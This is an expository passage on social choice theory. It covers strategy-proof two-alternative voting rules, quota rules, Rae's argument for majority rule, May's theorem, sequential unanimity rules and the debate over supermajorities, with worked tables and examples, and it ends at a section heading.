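Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao (2020), in *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference*, credit this description, for finite groups of voters, to Larsson and Svensson, who call the rules voting by committees. A committee here is the whole family of coalitions rather than a group of people. The name goes back at least to *Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991), in which voters can choose any subset of K objects. Each object has its own family of winning coalitions, and the group chooses an object if one of those coalitions supports it. A single yes-or-no decision is the case K = 1.

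A family can be described by its smallest coalitions, since all the others contain one of these. In the United Nations Security Council, for example, a substantive resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. If we ignore abstentions, there are 210 smallest winning coalitions, each consisting of the five permanent members and four of the other ten. The rule treats members very unequally, but no member can help a resolution by voting against it.

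A coalition can secure b exactly when it shares at least one member with every winning coalition for a. If it shares no member with some winning coalition for a, that winning coalition can still elect a. Otherwise, the voters outside the coalition don't contain a winning coalition for a, so a cannot win. In the Security Council, any single permanent member can therefore block a resolution, and so can any seven members.

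### Groups cannot gain either

In the Roman senate vote, two senators together could do what neither could do alone. With two alternatives, however, a strategy-proof rule also prevents manipulation by groups. Arribillaga and colleagues say that a group can manipulate if a joint misreport elects an alternative that every member prefers to the one that wins when they vote honestly. Suppose b wins the honest vote, but every member of a group prefers a. They already vote for a, so a misreport can only reduce its support. If extra support never hurts a, less support never helps it, and b still wins.

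*Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2012) compares different concepts of group strategy-proofness. One could, for instance, also count manipulations in which some members of the group gain and the others do not lose. This makes no difference here, because with two alternatives and strict ballots, each voter either gains or loses when the winner changes.

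The result needs a finite number of voters, as Basile and colleagues point out. Suppose infinitely many people vote, and a wins exactly when finitely many of them support it. No single ballot can change the result, so nobody can manipulate alone. But if everyone prefers a, b wins, and the voters can get a by all pretending to prefer b.

The result also covers only one decision at a time. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considers a committee of five that votes on many proposals by majority, where each member is equally likely to be for or against a proposal, independently of the others. A member who votes honestly gets their way 11/16 of the time. If three members agree to settle each question by a majority among themselves and then vote as a bloc, each of the three gets their way 12/16 of the time. The two outsiders lose all influence and get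 their way only half the time. This does not contradict the result for groups, because whenever the bloc changes an outcome, one of its members has voted against their own preference and is worse off on that vote. The bloc benefits all its members only over a series of votes, and only if they keep to the agreement.

For rules that are not strategy-proof, Arribillaga and colleagues ask when a group could recognize a profitable lie without knowing how anyone else will vote. They call such a lie obvious if the group can see the advantage just by comparing the outcomes that are possible when it votes honestly with those that are possible when it lies. Consider a rule for three voters under which b wins if voter 1 votes for b and voter 2 votes for a, and voter 3 decides in all other cases. If voters 1 and 2 both prefer b, they can guarantee b by having voter 2 vote for a, whereas if both vote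 honestly, voter 3 decides.

With two alternatives, an efficient rule avoids obvious group manipulations exactly when every coalition that can force an alternative can also force it by voting for it unanimously. Every efficient strategy-proof rule meets this condition, but so does the parity rule. Under the parity rule, any voter can reverse the result, so a coalition that leaves out even one voter cannot force an alternative. The condition seems too weak to replace strategy-proofness in a small committee, whose members often have a good idea of how the others will vote.

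### Anonymity and the quota theorem

Suppose a strategy-proof rule is also anonymous. Its outcome then depends only on how many voters cast each ballot, so if one coalition can secure a, every other coalition of the same size can too.

If coalitions of some size win, all larger coalitions win too, so there is a number k such that a wins exactly when it has at least k supporters. This is a quota rule, and k can be any whole number from 0 to n + 1. If k = 0, a always wins. If k = n + 1, a cannot reach the quota, so b always wins. Conversely, every quota rule is anonymous, because it only counts votes, and strategy-proof, because an extra vote cannot take an alternative below its quota. The strategy-proof and anonymous rules are therefore exactly the n + 2 quota rules, of which n are onto.

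*Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice* (Basile, Rao and Bhaskara Rao, 2020) credits this theorem to Hervé Moulin (1983) and extends it to voters who may be indifferent between the two alternatives. Many more rules are strategy-proof and anonymous when indifference is allowed.

A quota of k for a also sets a quota for b, which wins if at least n + 1 − k voters prefer it. With nine voters and k = 6, for example, b needs four votes. The two quotas add up to n + 1, so exactly one alternative reaches its quota at every profile. Grossi defines quota rules with the same quota for both alternatives, so a low quota can produce two winners.

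Neither condition alone produces this short list. An anonymous rule can make a win at any subset of the n + 1 possible vote totals, so there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ anonymous rules. With three voters there are 16, including the parity rule, under which a wins with exactly one or three votes. Also with three voters, 20 rules are strategy-proof, but only five are both strategy-proof and anonymous.

### The 20 strategy-proof rules for three voters

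We can find the strategy-proof rules among the 256 for three voters by listing the possible sets of smallest winning coalitions for a, none of which may contain another. Apart from the two constant rules, there are four cases:

- If no voter can secure a alone, the smallest coalitions are either one, two or three of the three possible pairs, which gives seven rules, or the group of all three voters, which gives one more.
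- If exactly one voter can secure a alone, the other two either can secure it together or cannot. There are three choices of voter, which makes six rules.
- If exactly two voters can each secure a alone, the third voter never matters, because any group that includes one of the two already wins. This gives three rules.
- If every voter can secure a alone, there is one rule.

The total is 8 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 20. The table shows one example of each type, and renumbering the voters gives the others.

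| a wins if these voters support it | Rules of this type | Smallest coalitions that secure a | Smallest coalitions that secure b | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (b always wins) | 1 | None | The empty coalition | Yes, k = 4 |
| 1 and 2 and 3 (unanimity for a) | 1 | {1,2,3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | Yes, k = 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | {1,2} | {1}, {2} | No |
| 1 and (2 or 3) | 3 | {1,2}, {1,3} | {1}, {2,3} | No |
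| 1 (dictator) | 3 | {1} | {1} | No |
| Any two (majority) | 1 | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | Yes, k = 2 |
| 1 or (2 and 3) | 3 | {1}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3} | No |
| 1 or 2 | 3 | {1}, {2} | {1,2} | No |
| 1 or 2 or 3 (unanimity for b) | 1 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2,3} | Yes, k = 1 |
| Always | 1 | The empty coalition | None | Yes, k = 0 |

Dictatorships are now only three of the 18 onto rules. Several of the others resemble real arrangements. If voter 1 is the chair, "1 and (2 or 3)" means a proposal needs the chair and at least one other member. Under "1 or (2 and 3)", the chair can approve a proposal alone, and the other two can together approve it over the chair's objection.

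The table is symmetric between a and b. Exchanging them turns "1 and 2" into "1 or 2", because if a needs the support of both voters, either one can secure b. The neutral rules, for which the same coalitions secure a and b, are majority and the three dictatorships. With four voters, there are 168 strategy-proof rules, but only six are anonymous.

### Choosing the quota

Strategy-proofness and anonymity are compatible with every quota. Majority rule is the familiar choice, but other quotas are also used. Rae mentions the United States Supreme Court, which reviews a case if four of its nine justices want to.

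Rae judges quotas from the position of someone who will live under the rule but does not yet know which proposals will come up. A proposal this person supports may fail, which becomes more common as the quota rises, or a proposal they oppose may pass, which becomes more common as the quota falls. Rae assumes that all members vote independently and are equally likely to be for or against a proposal, that every issue matters equally to everyone, and that the two kinds of loss are equally bad. The best quota is then the one that gives a voter the greatest chance of getting their way.

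To calculate this chance for a quota k between 1 and n, consider how the other n − 1 members vote. If exactly k − 1 of them support a, our voter decides the result and certainly gets their way. Otherwise the others have settled the matter, and our voter agrees with the result half of the time. The chance of getting one's way is therefore one half plus half the chance of being decisive:

1/2 + C(n − 1, k − 1)/2ⁿ

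Here C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 members from n − 1. For nine voters, the formula gives the following values.

| Votes that a needs | Chance that a voter gets their way |
|---|---|
| 5 (majority) | 63.7% |
| 4 or 6 | 60.9% |
| 3 or 7 | 55.5% |
| 2 or 8 | 51.6% |
| 1 or 9 | 50.2% |

Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that simple majority is best for committees of any size. If n is even, the formula gives a tie between the quotas n/2 and n/2 + 1, which differ only in whether a or b wins when the votes are equal. Majority has a modest advantage over nearby quotas. Requiring two-thirds lowers each of the nine voters' chances of getting the alternative they prefer by less than three percentage points, while requiring unanimity leaves them hardly better off than a coin toss would.

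Part of this argument holds without Rae's assumptions about probability. At each profile, a rule satisfies either the supporters of a or the supporters of b, and majority rule always satisfies the larger group. Majority rule therefore gives voters the highest average chance of getting their way, even if most proposals are popular or some members tend to vote together. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) present a general version, the Rae-Taylor-Fleurbaey theorem, in which some voters may count for more than others and weighted majority rules are best.

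But the average may be high even when the same minority keeps losing. If the same five of nine members agree on everything, the other four get their way only when they agree with those five. We need some symmetry among the voters, such as Rae assumes, to conclude that majority rule is best for each of them. Rae replies that factions can exploit others under other rules too. This is true, since a high quota lets a small group that likes the status quo block everyone else, but it does not make majority rule any better for the four.

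Nakada and colleagues also ask whether, when nobody knows how preferences will be distributed, a rule could leave every voter with at most an even chance of getting their way. The two-thirds rule can do this if, for example, exactly five of nine members support each proposal and chance determines which five. Every proposal then fails, and each voter gets their way only four ninths of the time. All of them would do better under a rule that always reached the opposite decision. If the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only anonymous rule that gives at least one voter a better than even chance under every possible distribution.

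Rae's assumption that both kinds of loss are equally bad is the easiest to question. Rae acknowledges that a conservative might give unwanted change more weight than unwanted stability. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, calculate the best quota when the stakes differ. Let G be the average gain to a supporter if a reform passes, and L the average loss to an opponent. With k supporters, the expected total gain is kG and the expected total loss is (n − k)L, so the reform is worthwhile if

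k > nL/(G + L)

If gains and losses are equal, this again gives majority rule. If opponents lose twice as much as supporters gain, the threshold is two thirds of the voters, and at exactly two thirds both decisions are equally good. People can therefore defend a two-thirds requirement for constitutional amendments on grounds of welfare, but only if they believe an amendment harms an opponent about twice as much as it benefits a supporter. The calculation also assumes that we can add up gains and losses across people, and that each voter's stake is an independent draw from the same distribution.

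When voters' stakes come from different distributions, every quota may perform poorly. In an example by Azrieli and colleagues, voters 1 and 2 each gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, and voter 3 gains or loses 1, with equal probability in each case. The best quota is unanimity, which yields an expected total gain of 21/8, or about 2.6. The rule "1 and 2" from the table, which is not anonymous, yields 5 because it leaves out the vote of voter 3, who has little at stake.

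Azrieli and colleagues find that an anonymous scheme can also reach 5 if voters report how much they gain or lose. It passes the reform if all the reports are positive, and also if they are 10, 10 and −1. Reporting honestly is then best for a voter on average, provided the others are honest too. But the scheme is not strategy-proof, because a voter who gains only 1 can pass the reform by claiming to gain 10 when the other two reports are 10 and −1. A strategy-proof rule cannot take the size of a reported gain into account, since every supporter would report whatever size helped the reform most. If the group also insists on anonymity, only the quota rules remain.

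None of these calculations includes the effort of reaching a decision. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, whose work Rae discusses, propose choosing the rule that minimizes the sum of the harm that other people's decisions may do to a member and the effort of reaching agreement. They see no general reason why majority rule should minimize this sum. Rae doubts that harm and effort can be added on a single scale, which makes the proposal hard to apply.

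Strategy-proof rules also differ in how easily voters can see that honesty is safe. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) applies a stricter standard, under which the worst possible result of an honest choice must be at least as good as the best possible result of a lie. The paper shows that unanimity is the only supermajority rule that meets this standard. Majority rule with three or more voters fails because the first person to vote may lose after voting honestly, if all the others disagree, and may win after voting dishonestly, if all the others vote for the alternative that person prefers.

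Among the 18 onto rules for three voters, majority is the only one that fails this standard. Each of the others can be carried out as a sequence of simple offers. For "1 and (2 or 3)", voter 1 may choose b immediately or pass the decision to voter 2, who may choose a or pass it to voter 3, who then chooses freely. This is an advantage if voters are suspicious or confused. For nine voters under Rae's assumptions, however, moving from majority to unanimity lowers each voter's chance of getting their way from 63.7% to 50.2%. It would probably be less harmful to keep majority and explain to voters that a vote for b can never help a.

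## Neutrality with two alternatives: majority rule and May's theorem

With two alternatives, the strategy-proof and anonymous rules are the quota rules, and most of them make one alternative harder to elect than the other. Neutrality forbids this bias. If we require neutrality instead of anonymity, voters may have unequal power, and many rules remain.

### A coalition or its complement

The only relabelling of two alternatives is the exchange of a and b. Suppose all ballots are strict, and let C be the coalition of voters who support a. After the exchange, everyone in C supports b and all the other voters support a. Neutrality requires the winner to change too. A rule is therefore neutral exactly when, for every coalition C, a wins with the support of either C or its complement, but not both.

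Three voters form eight coalitions, which make four pairs, each consisting of a coalition and its complement. A neutral rule makes exactly one coalition in each pair winning, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 rules are neutral. Twelve of these can be manipulated, including minority rule and the parity rule.

Strategy-proofness adds the condition that a winning coalition still wins when more voters join it. Hervé Moulin characterized the rules that meet both requirements by their smallest winning coalitions. As Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou state the theorem, a rule is strategy-proof and neutral if and only if we can find a collection M of non-empty coalitions with two properties:

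- No coalition in M contains another.
- A coalition contains some coalition in M exactly when it overlaps every coalition in M.

An alternative then wins when all the voters in some coalition in M support it.

To prove the theorem, take a strategy-proof and neutral rule and let M be the set of its minimal winning coalitions. None of them contains another. The empty coalition is not in M, because if it won, the coalition of all voters would win too, and a coalition and its complement cannot both win. Now take any coalition C. If C wins, it overlaps every coalition in M, since a winning coalition that did not overlap C would lie inside the complement of C, and the complement would then win as well. If C loses, its complement wins and so contains a coalition in M, which C does not overlap. Therefore C wins exactly when it overlaps every coalition in M.

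Conversely, suppose M has both properties, and let a coalition win if it contains some coalition in M. Adding voters to a winning coalition can't make it lose, so the rule is strategy-proof. If C and its complement both won, C would contain one coalition in M without overlapping another, which the second property excludes. If C loses, some coalition in M doesn't overlap it. That coalition lies inside the complement, so the complement wins. Exactly one of the two therefore wins, so the rule is neutral.

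Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou point out that these families are identical to the strong simple games of cooperative game theory. Pawelski and Szepietowski (2025), in *Counting Self-Dual Monotone Boolean Functions*, also describe them as maximal linked systems. In a linked system, any two coalitions share a voter, and the system is maximal if we cannot add another coalition without breaking this property. Winning coalitions must overlap because two disjoint ones could support different alternatives. Maximality ensures that the rule always produces a winner.

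With two voters, the coalitions {1} and {2} are complements, so one of these voters must be able to decide the outcome alone. Strategy-proofness and neutrality therefore make one of the two voters a dictator, even with only two alternatives.

### Asking voters in turn

Checking whether a long list of coalitions has Moulin's properties can be tedious. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou propose an easier description, called a sequential unanimity rule. It is an ordered list of groups of voters, ending with a single voter who belongs to no other group. We consult the groups in order, and the first group whose members all agree chooses the winner. The procedure always ends because the last group has only one member.

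Their main example is a panel of seven professors who must hire either Ann or Bob. Professors 1 and 2 are full professors with four votes each, 3 and 4 are associate professors with two each, and 5, 6 and 7 are assistant professors with one each. That makes 15 votes, so a candidate needs eight to win. The panel can reach the same result by asking for opinions in the order shown below. The last column assumes that each professor is equally likely to prefer either candidate, independently of the others.

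| Professors asked | Votes for each candidate so far | Chance that they settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 each | 1/2 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 each | 1/4 |
| 5 and 6 | 6 each | 1/8 |
| 7 | 7 each | 1/8 |

If professors 1 and 2 agree, their eight votes are enough. If they disagree, each candidate has four votes, and professors 3 and 4 can bring either one to eight by agreeing. On these assumptions, the panel has to ask an average of only 3.6 professors. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou count this as a main advantage of the procedure, because assessing a job candidate takes time.

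The list also gives all the smallest winning coalitions. Each contains the group that decides and one supporter from each earlier group, since those groups were split. There is one such coalition if professors 1 and 2 decide, two if professors 3 and 4 do, four if professors 5 and 6 do, and eight if professor 7 does, for a total of 15.

The rule is neutral but far from anonymous. A full professor's opinion is decisive half the time, an associate's a quarter of the time and an assistant's an eighth of the time. They get their preferred candidate with probability 75%, 62.5% and 56.3% respectively. Under simple majority, the probability is 65.6% for everyone.

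Every sequential unanimity rule is neutral, because a group that agrees on one alternative still agrees after every member switches sides. Every such rule is also strategy-proof. Suppose x wins and some voter prefers y. This voter can lie only by supporting x. The lie may make an earlier group agree on x, but it cannot make any group agree on y, and the group that chose x before still agrees on x. So x still wins.

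Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou also show that every strategy-proof and neutral rule can be described this way. To prove this, we put any voter i last and list before i, in any order, all the smallest winning coalitions that do not contain i. Suppose x wins under the original rule. Then some smallest winning coalition C unanimously supports x. Every coalition on the list overlaps C, so none can agree on the other alternative. If a coalition on the list agrees on x, the sequential rule elects x. If none does, C is not on the list, so C contains i, and i chooses x.

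With professor 7 last, this list contains seven coalitions before the final voter, which may be more than necessary. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou give an algorithm that shortens the list by replacing several coalitions with a group they have in common. For example, {3,4} can replace both {1,3,4} and {2,3,4} if we ask professors 1 and 2 first, because if those two disagree, one of them must side with professors 3 and 4 whenever 3 and 4 agree. The shortened list depends on who goes last. With professor 4 last, one possible sequence is {1,2}, {3,5,7}, {3,6,7}, {3,5,6}, {4}, which always elects the same candidate as the original list.

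### How many rules remain

Anonymity reduces this family to at most one rule. If a needs k votes to win, b needs n + 1 − k, and neutrality requires these quotas to be equal, so k = (n + 1)/2. This is majority rule when n is odd. When n is even, k is not a whole number and no such rule exists, because the voters may split equally and choosing a single winner would then violate anonymity or neutrality.

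| Voters | Strategy-proof | Also anonymous | Also neutral | Also anonymous and neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 168 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 7,581 | 7 | 81 | 1 |

These counts agree with known results about Boolean functions, which turn n inputs of 0 or 1 into a single 0 or 1. If we write 1 for a and 0 for b, every voting rule for two alternatives is a Boolean function. Strategy-proof rules are the monotone functions, which the Dedekind numbers count. Neutral rules are the self-dual functions, whose output flips when all the inputs flip. Pawelski and Szepietowski list 2, 4, 12 and 81 monotone self-dual functions for two to five inputs. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives the same numbers in its entry *Number of self-dual monotone Boolean functions of n variables*.

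In large groups, neutrality excludes far fewer rules than anonymity does. With nine voters, there are only 11 strategy-proof and anonymous rules, but more than 4 × 10²⁰ strategy-proof and neutral ones. A neutral rule's results when the last voter supports b determine all its other results, because reversing every vote reverses the result. Those results form a strategy-proof rule for the other n − 1 voters, so there are at most as many strategy-proof and neutral rules for n voters as strategy-proof rules for n − 1. Pawelski and Szepietowski prove that there are at least as many as there are strategy-proof rules for n − 2 voters. Neutrality therefore reduces the number of rules roughly as much as removing one or two voters would.

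We can write all 81 neutral rules for five voters as weighted majorities. Knuth (2005) gives the weights for the four types in which every voter matters in *Number of nonisomorphic self-dual monotone Boolean functions of n variables*. The other three types ignore at least one voter.

| Votes held by the five voters | Number of such rules |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 (dictator) | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 10 |
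| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (majority) | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 30 |

The last four rows add up to 46. *Number of self-dual monotonic Boolean functions on n variables* (Knuth, 2005) gives the same count for rules that depend on all five voters. The rules with weights 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 suit a committee with a strong chair, who loses only if all four other members vote the other way.

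Weights no longer suffice for six voters. Knuth notes that only 14 of the 23 types that use all six have a simple representation of this form. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou give an example with eight voters in which {2,3,6} and {3,4,7} win. If voters 6 and 7 swap places, the coalitions become {2,3,7} and {3,4,6}, and both lose. No weights can produce this result, because the swap leaves the combined weight of the two coalitions unchanged. A sequential unanimity rule still works, since it doesn't depend on weights.

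### May's theorem

May's theorem is close to the uniqueness of majority rule for odd n, but it allows voters to be indifferent and results to be tied, and May did not mention strategic voting. In his setting, majority rule elects whichever alternative more voters prefer, and declares a tie if the numbers are equal.

Neutrality now also requires that a tie stays a tie when all voters reverse their preferences. May requires positive responsiveness instead of strategy-proofness. Suppose a wins or ties, and one voter then shifts towards a, either from b to indifference or a, or from indifference to a. If no other ballot changes, a must now win.

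May's theorem states that majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. It clearly has all three properties. May's proof that no other rule does starts from profiles where the two sides are equal in number.

Anonymity means that the result depends only on how many voters prefer a, how many prefer b and how many are indifferent. Suppose equal numbers prefer a and b. If everyone reverses their preference, these numbers stay the same, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, and only a tie stays the same when reversed, so the result must be a tie.

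Suppose a leads by one vote. If one of its supporters became indifferent, the two sides would be equal and the result would be a tie. Positive responsiveness then requires a to win when this voter supports it again. Since a wins with a lead of one, the same argument shows that it wins with a lead of two and, by induction, with any larger lead. By neutrality, b also wins whenever it leads.

The theorem does not depend on indifferent voters, and List states it for voters who must choose a side. If n is even, the same proof works, except that moving a voter from b to a now raises a's lead by two. If n is odd, equal support is impossible, so we must start from a lead of one. Suppose a leads by one and does not win. By neutrality, b does not win when it leads by one, so a wins or ties in that case. If one voter then switches from b to a, a leads by one and wins by positive responsiveness, which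 contradicts the assumption.

May showed that none of the conditions is redundant by finding, for each one, a rule that violates only that condition. As we have seen, a double vote for one voter violates only anonymity, and a two-thirds requirement violates only neutrality. A rule that declares a tie unless all voters agree violates only positive responsiveness. May also lists a fourth condition, decisiveness, which requires exactly one result for every profile. A rule that adopted both alternatives whenever the sides were equal would violate it, but our definition of a voting rule already includes this condition.

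Anonymity could be somewhat weaker. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2020), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, point out that it is enough to require it for even permutations of the voters, those produced by an even number of swaps between two voters. With four or more voters and only three possible ballots, two voters must cast the same ballot. Swapping those two as well turns an odd permutation into an even one without changing the resulting profile.

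### Responsiveness is more than honesty

Positive responsiveness implies strategy-proofness, but the converse does not hold. To compare them, we need to know how voters rank a tie. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou assume that a voter who prefers a to b ranks a tie below a victory for a and above a victory for b. This is reasonable if, for example, a coin toss settles ties.

Under this assumption, a rule is strategy-proof exactly when extra support for an alternative never worsens its result. Positive responsiveness guarantees this, but it also requires that one extra supporter be enough to break any tie. If ties are impossible and ballots are strict, this extra requirement never applies, so the two conditions are equivalent.

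Once ties are possible, many unresponsive rules are strategy-proof. For example, suppose a rule declares a tie unless everyone agrees. When voters disagree, the result is a tie, and no voter can improve on it by switching to the other side. Even a rule that always declares a tie is strategy-proof, because voters who have no influence cannot gain by lying.

When ballots are strict and ties are allowed, each strategy-proof, anonymous and neutral rule is determined by a single number q. As with the quota rules, anonymity and strategy-proofness imply that a wins when it has at least q supporters. Neutrality implies that b also needs q votes, and the result is a tie if neither side reaches q. Since both sides cannot win at once, q must be more than half of n. If q = n + 1, every vote ends in a tie. With five voters, q can be 3, 4, 5 or 6, so there are four such rules.

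| Votes needed by either side | Results with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 supporters of a | Share of profiles that end in a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (majority) | a, a, a, b, b, b | 0 |
| 4 | a, a, tie, tie, b, b | 62.5% |
| 5 (unanimity) | a, tie, tie, tie, tie, b | 93.75% |
| 6 (always a tie) | All ties | 100% |

Among anonymous and neutral rules that satisfy a weak form of responsiveness, in which one vote need not break a tie, majority rule has the fewest ties. *A tour of social choice theory* (Manning, 2025) states May's theorem in this form. If ties are not allowed, majority rule is the only such rule when the number of voters is odd, and no such rule exists when it is even.

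Whether one vote should always break a tie is debatable. A club divided 501 to 499 over a merger may reasonably conclude that it has not made up its mind. But if it treats the result as a tie and cannot postpone the decision, it needs some other way to choose, which could reintroduce a bias or depend on chance. The case for positive responsiveness is therefore strongest when the group must decide now, though voters can have an incentive to vote honestly without it.

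### Majority rule with three alternatives

May suggested that the general problem reduces to two alternatives, since we can build a group's choices from its preferences between pairs. Kenneth Arrow objected that this is true only if the group's preferences are transitive, meaning that if the group prefers a to b and b to c, it also prefers a to c. He added that with more than two alternatives, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up voters' rankings.

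Together, strategy-proofness, anonymity and neutrality force a rule to follow the majority in certain contests between two of the alternatives, and the results of these contests can conflict. This gives a short proof that no rule for three or more alternatives has all three properties, without the search for a dictator used to prove the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

Suppose a strategy-proof, anonymous and neutral rule exists for three or more alternatives, with strict ballots and an odd number of voters, at least three. It is onto, because neutrality lets us turn any winner into any other by relabelling. It is therefore monotone and efficient, as every onto, strategy-proof rule is. If all voters put a and b in the top two places and rank the other alternatives below them in the same fixed order, the winner is a or b by efficiency. On these profiles, the rule chooses between two alternatives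 and is still strategy-proof, anonymous and neutral, so it must be majority rule. The same holds for every other pair.

The conflict comes from what List calls Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet. In Manning's example with nine voters, three rank abc, four rank bca and two rank cab. The majority preferences form a cycle, because voters prefer a to b by five to four, b to c by seven to two, and c to a by six to three.

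One of the three alternatives must win at this profile. Suppose it is a. The three abc voters can change to acb, and the four bca voters to cab, without moving anything from below a to above it, so a still wins by monotonicity. But all nine voters now rank b last, and six of them prefer c to a, so the rule must follow the majority and elect c, which is a contradiction. The table shows similar contradictions for b and c.

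| Supposed winner | The three abc voters report | The four bca voters report | The two cab voters report | Majority winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | acb | cab | cab | c, by 6 to 3 |
| b | abc | bac | abc | a, by 5 to 4 |
| c | bca | bca | cba | b, by 7 to 2 |

The argument works for any odd number of voters greater than one. We divide the voters into three blocs, each with less than half of them, and give the blocs the ballots abc, bca and cab. Whichever alternative wins, the two blocs that do not rank it first form a majority, and both prefer the same other alternative to it. If there are more than three alternatives, we place the others at the bottom of every ballot in a fixed order, and efficiency prevents them from winning.

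For even n, we can get a contradiction without a cycle. Suppose half of the voters rank a first and b second, the other half rank b first and a second, and everyone ranks the remaining alternatives in the same order below them. By efficiency, a or b wins. Exchanging the names a and b leaves the number of each ballot unchanged, so anonymity requires the same winner, but neutrality requires the other one.

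This proof is easier than Reny's, but its conclusion is weaker. It shows that no strategy-proof rule treats all voters and all alternatives equally, but leaves open whether a rule that treats some voters or alternatives differently could be strategy-proof without having a dictator. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem excludes such rules as well.

### Should a rule be neutral?

May's theorem has been used to argue against supermajority rules, which require more than a simple majority for a change. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* discusses this argument in response to Adrian Vermeule's review of *Counting the Many*, a book on supermajority rules by the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg. An ordinary supermajority rule is anonymous, so the dispute is mainly about neutrality. The theorem shows that anyone who rejects majority rule must give up at least one of May's conditions,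 but it cannot settle the dispute, because defenders of supermajorities may be happy to give up neutrality.

It is hard to insist on neutrality when one mistake is worse than the other. List gives the presumption of innocence in jury trials as a possible justification for a bias. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, and that each juror independently reaches the correct judgment with probability p. If the jurors vote as they judge, the odds of guilt after the vote are

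(p/(1 − p))^(votes to convict − votes to acquit)

If the two errors are equally bad, the jury should convict whenever the odds of guilt are better than even, which means following the majority. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. On that view, the jury should convict only if the odds are at least ten to one. With p = 0.7, a lead of two votes gives odds of about 5.4 to one, and a lead of four gives nearly 30 to one. A jury of twelve should therefore convict on a vote of eight to four, but not on a vote of seven to five.

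This is a good argument against neutrality, but it supports only a small bias in a large jury. The required lead does not grow with the size of the jury, so 52 votes to 48 would be enough under the same assumptions. A fixed fraction such as two thirds might instead be defended on the ground that jurors who hear the same misleading witness tend to make the same mistake. Their votes are then not independent, so a lead of four is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

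A strong bias can also discourage honest voting, even among jurors who all want the correct verdict. List notes that a juror may do better to vote against their own judgment, because a vote matters only when it is decisive. Suppose conviction requires all twelve votes. A juror who leans towards acquittal can change the result only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven are honest, the odds of guilt are nearly 4,800 to one even after we count this juror's doubts, so the juror should vote to convict. The quota of eight removes the problem in this example, because a doubtful juror is decisive when the others split seven to four for conviction, and an honest vote to acquit is then the right choice. This is consistent with the strategy-proofness of quota rules, which concerns voters who already know which result they prefer, whereas the jurors' preferences here depend on what the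 others have noticed.

A defender of neutrality can reply that the presumption of innocence need not affect how we count votes. We can ask each juror whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and then treat yes and no alike. Federal juries in the United States answer this question under a symmetrical voting rule, since they must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit. If they cannot agree, the prosecution may try the case again. This reply seems right as far as it goes, although the question itself still favors the defendant.

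Constitutional amendments raise a different issue, because there may be no correct answer for voters to find. The usual argument for a supermajority is that people plan around existing rules, so a narrow majority should not be able to rewrite them every time the majority shifts. But a supermajority rule protects whatever is already in place, so the same preferences can lead to opposite results depending on whether a policy is already in force. Suppose nine legislators need six votes for any change, and five of them favour a certain policy. They cannot introduce the policy if it is not yet in force, but if it is, their four opponents cannot repeal it.

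Supermajority rules may therefore fail to protect the minorities who most need protection. A minority that benefits from the present rules can block change, while one that suffers under them needs more allies to change them than it would under majority rule. In the United States Senate, opponents of civil rights bills long used the supermajority required to end debate to block them. Stability can justify some bias towards a constitution that treats people fairly, but it is a poor reason to make an unfair one harder to change.

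Goodin and List (2006), in *Special majorities rationalized*, argue that complaints about conservative bias apply only to asymmetrical rules, where one alternative is the default. A symmetrical rule could require two thirds for either side to win. Such a rule is neutral, but they acknowledge that it often gives no definite verdict, and they suggest practical ways to settle these cases. The choice of method matters for a constitutional amendment, because if the old constitution stays in force when neither side reaches two thirds, the symmetrical rule has the same effect as the asymmetrical one.

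## When voters and alternatives cannot both be treated equally

A group that adopts a supermajority rule chooses to give up neutrality. Some groups have to give up either neutrality or anonymity even if they want both, because no rule for their number of voters and alternatives has both properties and always picks a single winner. This conflict arises even when everyone votes honestly, so we can ignore strategy for now.

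*Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives the simplest case, in which two voters disagree about two alternatives, a and b. Swapping the names a and b has the same effect as swapping the two voters' ballots, so neutrality requires the winner to change and anonymity requires it to stay the same. The same conflict arises in any evenly split vote between two alternatives.

This generalizes to any profile with a symmetry, meaning a relabelling of the alternatives that doesn't change how many voters cast each ballot. If a symmetry turns x into another alternative y, then x cannot win, because after the relabelling neutrality would require y to win and anonymity would require x to win. So the winner must be an alternative that every symmetry leaves unchanged, and some profiles have no such alternative.

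### Moulin's condition

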